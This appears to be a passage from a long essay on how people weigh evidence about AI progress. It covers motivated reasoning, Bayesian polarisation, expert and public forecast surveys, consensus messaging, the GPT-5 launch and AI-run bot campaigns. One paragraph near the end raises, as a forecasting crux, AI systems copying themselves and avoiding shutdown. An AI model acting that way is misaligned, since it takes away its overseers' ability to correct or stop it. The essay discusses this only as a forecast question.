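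Attempts to replicate the numeracy effect have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. This is evidence against the claim that numerical skill makes the bias worse, but not against the bias itself.

The other finding was the "backfire effect", which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010. Some conservatives in their study believed more firmly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found almost no sign of the effect. On average, people moved towards the facts, even facts that embarrassed their own side. So there is little reason to fear that showing doubters good evidence about AI will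 make them doubt more.

### Desire or prior belief?

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected in 2020 that the usual experiments can't separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. Experimenters can randomly assign which study a person reads, but not the person's politics. Supporters and opponents of gun control differ in both their wishes and their prior beliefs, and either difference could produce the biased ratings.

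A simple model shows how. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder. Half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are flawed and reach either answer by chance. If the reader sees a study that found deterrence, the probability that it is sound is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

The same calculation gives 0.34 for a study that found no deterrence. A reader who began at 20% should rate the two studies the other way round. Neither reader wants a particular answer to be true, yet each thinks better of the study that agrees with them. After reading one study of each kind, both should return to exactly the beliefs they started with. Researchers found something close to this when they repeated the 1979 experiment and measured opinions directly.

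An engineer who has seen coding agents fail for a year is justified in scrutinizing a study that reports a large speed-up. But if the engineer rejects the study because they believe AI doesn't help, then cites the lack of good studies as further evidence that AI doesn't help, they are counting the same doubt twice.

In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how motive affects judgment by randomly assigning pairs of students the roles of plaintiff and defendant in a real accident case. The students predicted what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for accuracy. When they learned their roles before reading the case file, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,500 on average. When they read the file first, the difference was about $7,000. Because the roles were random, prior beliefs can't explain the result. It is some of the best evidence that motive distorts judgment,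 and it suggests that the distortion happens mostly while people take the evidence in. Someone who joins an AI company, or who builds a following as a critic of AI, already has a role when they read any later evidence.

### When honest people should agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, people who reason well and honestly must agree even if they have seen different evidence. If two people start with the same prior probabilities and both update them correctly, they can't hold different probabilities for an event once their probabilities for that event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

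Suppose two testers both start by thinking it 50% likely that a model can do some task. Each privately runs a separate test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. One sees a pass and announces 80%, while the other sees a failure and announces 20%. Each can now work out what the other saw, so both move to 50% without showing each other the tests. With more complicated evidence, one exchange may not be enough, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that people who keep announcing their revised probabilities will reach agreement if the number of possible observations is finite.

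By this reasoning, Anthropic's redactions alone should not have kept people from agreeing. If readers had shared METR's starting assumptions and been certain of its honesty and competence, they could have relied on its published conclusion in place of the missing data. People who still disagree must be breaking at least one of the conditions, and in practice they break several. They start with different beliefs about how hard it is to build a thinking machine, and they doubt each other's honesty or skill. Most of them also never state a probability, and a listener can learn almost nothing about what a speaker has seen from a claim like "AI is overhyped".

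### Moving apart on the same evidence

Both readers in the earlier example raised their belief in a company's claim, but by such different amounts that the announcement widened the gap between them. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence while both follow the rules of probability.

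This can't happen if the evidence depends only on the claim in dispute and both people understand that dependence in the same way. It becomes possible when the evidence also depends on some other fact about which they disagree. Take a company that announces a dangerous new model and declines to release it, and suppose everyone accepts these chances of its doing so:

| | If the model is as capable as the company says | If it isn't |
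|---|---|---|
| A cautious company | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A commercially driven company | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A cautious company mostly holds back models that really are dangerous. A commercial company would rather sell a model capable enough to be dangerous, and is more tempted to hold back a disappointing one and cite danger as the reason. Two readers both start out thinking it 50% likely that a company's new model is highly capable, but one thinks it 90% likely that the company is cautious and the other thinks it only 10% likely. When the company announces that it is holding the model back because it is dangerous, the trusting reader's estimate of the model's ability rises to 76% and the distrustful reader's falls to 36%.

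In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, some people took its restriction as a sign of its power, and others as a sign of marketing. Benoît and Dubra (2016) similarly argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that the students' polarisation in the 1979 experiment is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

Polarisation on its own is therefore poor evidence of bias, though real people may still be biased. The two accounts predict different responses to further evidence. If the readers above learn for certain that the company is cautious, both should end at 80% and stop arguing, whereas a motivated reader would find some other fact to dispute.

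### Motives on every side

People who follow AI have many reasons to want one answer or the other. Shareholders, employees paid partly in shares, and consultants who sell help with adopting AI gain if models are as good as the companies claim, while investors who have bet against AI stocks gain if they aren't. Programmers and illustrators may prefer to believe that a machine can't do their work. Organisations that work on AI risk find it easier to raise money when the risk looks close. Almost anybody who has made a public forecast would like it to come true, including academics who have published for decades on what neural networks would never manage.

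Motives don't always predict what people say. Fowler, the veteran programmer, had good reason to belittle coding agents out of professional pride, but adopted them instead. The effect of fear is even harder to predict. A frightened person may deny a danger for comfort or exaggerate it to be safe, so fear alone doesn't explain why someone holds either view.

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan notes that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. He adds that seeing this only in people who disagree with us may itself be motivated reasoning.

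A dispute among forecasters shows that knowing someone's motive for a claim does little to settle whether the claim is true. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Its summary described them as the group most bullish about automated forecasting, with a median prediction that AI would beat their own benchmark score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in AI not replacing them. But the superforecasters have much the same interest, and if the summary is right, most of them predicted that AI would beat them. Readers can judge the objection only by checking the survey's wording and answers.

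Financial interest has also been a poor guide to accuracy lately. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18. They had also seen unreleased models, which may explain their accuracy. And in a period of fast progress, someone who always predicts fast progress will look wise. Todd also admits to having underestimated progress in a 2025 article that argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. This implies that the article's critics were even further off.

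### Do people mark down AI's reasoning?

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, tried to measure bias about AI directly. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and the other by a student. The chatbot's passage was clearly structured but cited invented evidence, while the student's was livelier but less tightly argued. Participants scored the logic of each from 1 to 5. They weren't told who wrote which, but about nine in ten guessed correctly.

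The student's passage scored higher than the chatbot's, both among people who had just heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument (3.78 to 3.46) and among those who hadn't (4.20 to 3.56). People tended to praise the strengths of the passage they preferred and overlook its faults. Those who preferred the chatbot's passage believed its fabricated research was real, while those who preferred the student's mistook fluency for logic. In a follow-up with 233 volunteers, Cun and colleagues added 23 statements about AI writing and concluded that people's opinion of AI's logic significantly influenced their scores.

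The observation about overlooked faults is believable, but the conclusion about influence is weak. The researchers measured opinions without changing them, so the passages may have shaped what people thought of AI instead of the reverse. Their averages also appear to contradict the conclusion. People who scored the chatbot's passage higher gave AI's logic an average of 3.46 out of 6, and people who scored the passage lower gave AI's logic 3.76. Either the columns are mislabeled, or people who thought better of AI's logic scored the chatbot's passage lower.

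Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, changing the labels on the texts. Their raters couldn't tell human from AI writing without labels, but strongly preferred texts labeled "Human Generated", even when the labels had been swapped. This is clear evidence that beliefs about AI affect how people judge its work, but less clear evidence of motive, because someone who has often caught chatbots inventing facts has a reason to give the label some weight. Neither experiment involved agents doing long tasks, the subject of most of the present argument.

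### Correction or evasion?

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder each time a model does what they had said it couldn't. Their favourite example is mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and later a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

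After models solved some Erdős problems, some critics replied that perhaps no human had seriously tried to solve them, or that a similar solution was already in print. This stricter standard was fair because it named a specific way a model could succeed without much originality, and anyone could check it by searching the literature. A Millennium Prize problem easily meets that standard, since mathematicians had tried hard to solve it for decades. A critic who then invented a new excuse to dismiss a model's proof of one would be evading the evidence.

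In a passage Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Ord grants what the models have done and asks about something else that mathematicians do, so he isn't taking back an earlier test. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both statements can be true, so someone who agrees with Ord has not lost the argument about proofs. But they should be able to say in advance what a powerful question from a machine would look like.

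Probability theory offers a check on evasion. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a doubter thinks it 30% likely that AI can do original mathematics, expects with 40% probability that it will solve some famous problem this year, and would drop to 20% if it failed. Then a success has to raise the doubter to 45%, because

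0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30.

Anyone who would have treated a failure as evidence against AI must treat a success as evidence for it. They may still say that 45% is well short of proof, but they can't dismiss the success entirely unless they have learned something new about how the model achieved it.

Enthusiasts also change their standards after seeing results. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its forecasts depend partly on the time horizon a model would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". That made the target easier to reach after a model had done well. The change may have been sensible,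 and Kokotajlo disclosed both it and his reason. But "impressiveness" is a vaguer reason than the critics gave about the Erdős problems, and enthusiasts would probably object if a sceptic raised the requirement to nine years for a similarly vague reason.

### Who changed their minds in November 2026

If motives blocked evidence completely, people with public positions would never abandon them. Several did so in a single month.

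Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, once put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have placed superintelligence most of a decade away. On 13 November he said AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' inability to learn on the job held them back, which made his earlier view hard to revise.

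Patel credits three months of debates and several pieces of evidence, starting with METR's assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI had reported that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic had reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because spending doesn't measure output and Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

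The mathematical results mattered a great deal to Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at. Laboratories mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training work better, and care little for theory, so a tireless system that tries many combinations of known ideas could do very well. This is an argument, not just a report of a mood, but it has a weakness. A computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas testing a training recipe at full scale may take weeks and a lot of money.

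The AI Futures Project changed its forecast three days before Patel did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put actual progress five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

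The group's members had moved away from 2027 when the evidence went against it, even though that year had made them famous. FutureSearch, which helped write the original forecast, recounts that in 2025 Kokotajlo's median estimate for superhuman programming slipped to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to roughly 2032, partly because progress had been slower than expected. People who mainly wanted to protect *AI 2027* would hardly have published those later dates.

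Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) links the experts' earlier dates to AI speeding up research and possibly creating a runaway loop.

These changes of mind are evidence that people can still be persuaded after committing to a position in public. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because they aren't independent. METR's estimate was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's shift and one of Patel's reasons, so an error in it would have misled both. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project also worked with Patel on parts of the essay. All of them moved towards a view that many people around them already held. People want to have been right, but they also want to agree with their friends. A podcaster also loses few listeners by predicting superintelligence,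 while a sceptic with a sceptical audience would have had more to lose by changing position.

Other people looked at the same month and didn't change their minds. One reader asked Patel, "do you have a real job where you use this stuff", and added that daily use showed nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he uses the models every day and agrees that they can't yet automate most office work because they lack basic learning abilities. The reader may well be right about that job, but Patel's forecast depends on what happens inside a few laboratories, which neither of them can see directly.

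The remaining gap among specialists is smaller than it sounds. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

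## How the public learns what experts think

Erdil and Kokotajlo have each spent years on the question they disagree about. Most people can't do that, so they have to rely on what experts seem to think, and they often see two experts disagreeing.

When two experts disagree in public, what people can infer about the field depends on how the two were chosen. If 97% of a field shares a view, two members picked at random will disagree only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.058). In an evenly split field, they will disagree half the time. Disagreement between a random pair is therefore fairly strong evidence of a divided field, with a likelihood ratio of about 9. But a television producer who always books one guest from each side will get a disagreement whatever the field thinks, so viewers can learn the arguments from such a programme but not how many experts accept each one.

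*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI is improving. Two economists who give opposite economic forecasts may therefore agree about how fast AI is improving.

### What experts and the public believe

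Surveys show how many experts hold each view, but few ask what AI can do now. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with general perceptions of AI or trust in it, and the papers used the word "trust" an average of more than 100 times each. Researchers have learned much more about whether people trust AI than about what people think it can do.

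The best current comparison comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these answers from April and May:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
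| Year in which AI will do so for eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

The public and the experts almost agreed about what AI would be able to do within eight months, which is nearly a question about present ability. They may have agreed partly because the institute's questions usually include background figures, and the latest measurement when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so that model had already passed the public's figure for the end of the year and come close to the experts'. On the longer-term question, the public expected progress to take seven years longer than the experts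 did.

The gap in hopes depends heavily on which members of the public researchers ask. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans a very similar question about the next 20 years. Its results, published in 2025, showed that 56% of AI experts were positive, close to the institute's figure, but only 17% of the public were. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, and found that 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners thought AI was already having a negative effect on society. They recruited through email lists, social media and Reddit, so their percentages are a poor guide to whole populations.

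Loakman and Lin also asked whether AI can be creative. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea, compared with 32% of practitioners. Some of this gap probably comes from different definitions of "creative" rather than different views of what AI can do. People who think creativity requires intention can reject the idea without doubting that a model writes good stories.

Experts and the public can also hold similar beliefs about AI but want different things done about it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel, and the median member of the public gave a 5% chance. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%. Yet 41% of the public agreed that developers should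 never build such a system, compared with 17% of researchers. So a survey that finds the public more worried than experts doesn't show that the two groups disagree about what AI can do.

### Does learning of a consensus change minds?

Climate researchers have studied what happens when people learn that scientists agree. In the gateway belief model, a person who hears about a scientific consensus raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. This changes what they believe about the subject, which changes what they want governments and others to do.

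van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Some read one of several versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group didn't. The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 12.8 percentage points. In the fitted model, each of those points went with a rise of 0.15 points, on a 100-point scale, in the belief that humans cause climate change. That makes about 1.9 points in all (12.8 × 0.15). Multiplying the coefficients along every route from the message to support for public action gives only about half a point out of 100.

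In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan reanalysed the data and objected that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that a badly specified statistical model had hidden this. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and indirectly influenced support, and they cited a large replication.

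In a later experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) made the comparison Kahan had asked for on a much larger scale. They randomly gave 10,527 people either a consensus message or a control text, and reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The effect on perceived agreement among scientists was 0.47, which puts the average reader of the message above about 68% of the control group. The effect was 0.06 on belief that climate change is happening and 0.10 on belief that humans cause it. An effect of 0.10 puts the average reader above only 54% of the control group. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, with an interval that included zero.

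These results show that the message does change beliefs, as van der Linden and colleagues maintained, but the changes are so small that Kahan was right to doubt their practical importance. The participants were volunteers, about two-thirds of whom had a university degree, and their average estimate of the agreement was already about 85%. People with less accurate estimates had more to learn. The message corrected estimates at least as well among people who distrusted climate scientists as among those who trusted them, which is more consistent with the correction experiments than with the fear of a backlash.

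Većkalov and colleagues also tested a message which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This message did no more than the original to make people worry or support action. People already had a fairly accurate idea of the 88% figure, and the researchers also suggest that it may be too low to persuade, because even a little visible dissent weakens a consensus message.

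### False balance

False balance means giving two positions equal treatment when the evidence or expert opinion overwhelmingly favours one. In the best-known study of it, *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. The reporters were following a normal rule of fair journalism, but their readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly divided.

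News coverage can change how much people think experts agree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites research in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space.

Coverage of AI can have the same fault, but only on questions that experts have mostly settled. A programme that gave equal time to someone who denied that frontier models can write working software would mislead its audience. Specialists are divided on whether AI will match the best human researchers by 2028, so a debate between two of them represents expert opinion fairly. A debate can still exaggerate the division by leaving out moderate views. If one guest expects superintelligence next year and the other calls the field a fraud, viewers won't hear the view of the typical expert on the institute's panel.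 That expert sees an 80% chance that AI will outperform skilled professionals at nearly all desk work this century, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does.

### Manufactured doubt

People manufacture doubt when they have an interest in inaction and pay to make a question look more open than they know it to be. The standard example is tobacco. In 1953 a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds reviewed the medical literature for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The following January, Reynolds and other leading American cigarette makers published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers telling smokers there was no proof of such a link. An executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived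 the public for decades.

The method works partly because people care what experts think. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments with 962 Americans in total. Misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and their support for action fell with those estimates.

One sign of manufactured doubt about AI would be a difference between what the doubters know and what they tell the public. Stenberg was honest in doubting the claims about Mythos, and he published his team's verdict on all five flaws Mythos had reported in curl, so anyone could dispute the reasoning. AI companies usually profit when people believe in their products, unlike cigarette makers, who profited from doubt about what their product did. AI companies could still gain from doubt about AI's dangers, but the difference METR found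 between the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report is much less serious than the tobacco companies' conduct.

### A consensus message needs a consensus

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* recommends telling people about a strong scientific consensus "when a scientific consensus exists". Climate scientists have a consensus and an international panel that states it. The settled points about what AI can do now could support a modest message, such as that agents complete some long technical tasks without help. But the surveys above provide no figure comparable to the 97%, because most of their questions are about the future.

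Experts disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, and they have often been wrong as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. Many doubters thought such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI, or pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Others mentioned the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award.

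In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. This was the work with an unreleased version of Claude that Mills mentioned in Axios. Anyone who had told the public in 2025 that "experts think this is unlikely before 2030" would have described the experts correctly but given people the wrong expectation. One event that experts thought 10% likely doesn't prove they were careless. But forecasters had underestimated AI progress before, so a consensus message about AI should at least give the date of the survey behind it.

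### Experts who argued for months

People can still disagree widely about AI after months of discussion, which suggests that their disagreement doesn't come mainly from not having heard the other side. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting and discussing these threats in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

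The institute then brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics who weren't. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024). The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

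The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but many participants didn't credit the arguments for their change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk. The groups were still very far apart at the end, when moving the median sceptic to the worried group's view would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210, down from about 330 at the start.

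Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so different views of what AI will be able to do don't explain much of it either. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

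The collaboration is only weak evidence that disputes about present ability can't be resolved, because its participants disagreed about events decades away, which no test can settle now. One of the questions most likely to narrow their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. Still, this suggests that the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, would respond to a demonstration.

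Small changes of mind are also normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against actual outcomes. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology.

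Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so those results don't show whom to trust about catastrophe. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which suggests that the public should usually prefer a survey to a single impressive expert. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the experts share, as they did about AI in 2022, but experts can correct such errors. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue.

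### The launch of GPT-5

Most people hear about AI when a company launches a product, not by reading surveys of experts. A launch can give a misleading idea of how fast the technology is improving.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. A chart in the launch broadcast had a taller bar for a score of 52.8% than for one of 69.1%. The software that chose a model for each question failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, which many users were fond of, but soon had to bring it back for subscribers. Marcus called the new model overhyped and underwhelming. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, since the leading models had similar scores.

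The size of GPT-5's advance depends on which earlier model it is compared with. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, more than 25 times the roughly 5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only about 1.5 times the roughly hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025. At METR's trend at the time, a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown about 1.4 times in the four months after o3. GPT-5 was slightly above that trend, but it disappointed people who expected another leap like the one to GPT-4, because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names.

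A launch also shows the public only what a company has decided to sell. Three weeks before this launch, OpenAI had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that capable for months. Some users saw a larger change than the critics did. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

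The critics were right that GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's promotion. That was a good reason to discount the company's next promise, but it gave them little reason to think that progress had stalled. Sacks was also right that the leading models were close together, but all of them could still be improving quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model that led Fowler to give up writing code by hand, less than four months after GPT-5 came out, and announced Mythos Preview the following April.

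Experts raised their estimates of AI's future importance more than the public did. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The survey can't show why the public's average rose so little, but someone whose news of AI came mainly from the GPT-5 launch would have had little reason to raise their estimate.

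## Synthetic commenters and the suspicion they cause

People also learn about new models from strangers online, for instance in a thread where dozens of programmers praise a coding agent. Some of those strangers may be synthetic commenters, which are automated accounts or AI-written personas that present themselves as people with opinions.

### Real people who resemble fake ones

A paid advocate who posts under their own name isn't a synthetic commenter, even if they hide the payment. A company has to recruit each advocate, whereas one operator can run thousands of automated accounts.

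Real people can also sound alike because they copied the same text. According to SEATCA's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, more than a quarter of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian government consultation contained text from a tobacco and vaping industry campaign. This is astroturfing, in which a company secretly runs what looks like a grassroots movement.

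People who write with AI are harder to classify. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops that led customers to an AI tool for responding to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco rules. The tool asked multiple-choice questions, then offered to write a first-person response for the customer to send. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that journalists ran some 65,000 responses to the consultation through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed about 30% as AI-written.

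DutchNews called the responses from the tool fake. Philip Morris replied that users had kept full control of their text and that its critics wanted to discredit thousands of real citizens (Torbidoni, 2026, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*). If a customer agreed with a text and chose to send it, the opinion was real, even if the customer wrote little of the text. But almost all of the tool's roughly 50 ready-made answers opposed stricter rules, so the number of responses is a poor measure of public opinion.

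### Two separate harms

Synthetic commenters misrepresent what people believe. The fear of them also does harm, because it lets readers dismiss real people, even in a thread with no bots.

Suppose that a thread full of praise for a coding agent appears with probability 0.6 if the agent is good and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who began at 50% should become about 86% sure that the agent is good. Now suppose the reader sees a 30% chance that somebody would have faked such a thread whatever the agent was like. The two probabilities become

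- if the agent is good: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72
- if it isn't: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The ratio falls to about 1.9, and the reader ends up only 66% sure. That is right if 30% is a fair estimate of the risk. If the real risk is 3%, the ratio should be about 4.8, and the reader has discarded most of the evidence. As with company announcements, suspicion can justify ignoring the praise but not concluding that the agent is bad.

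### Chinese accounts and American data centres

The best-documented synthetic commenters in a debate about AI opposed building data centres. On 27 August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* describes posts about electricity prices and strained power grids, and AI-generated cartoons of data centre operators growing rich at families' expense. X didn't disclose what the other accounts posted about, or how many people had seen any of the posts.

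Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centres.

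A search for one hashtag could have missed others. But according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive*, OpenAI had described what seems to be the same campaign in June, after the campaign's operators used ChatGPT to produce their material. OpenAI, too, had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout".

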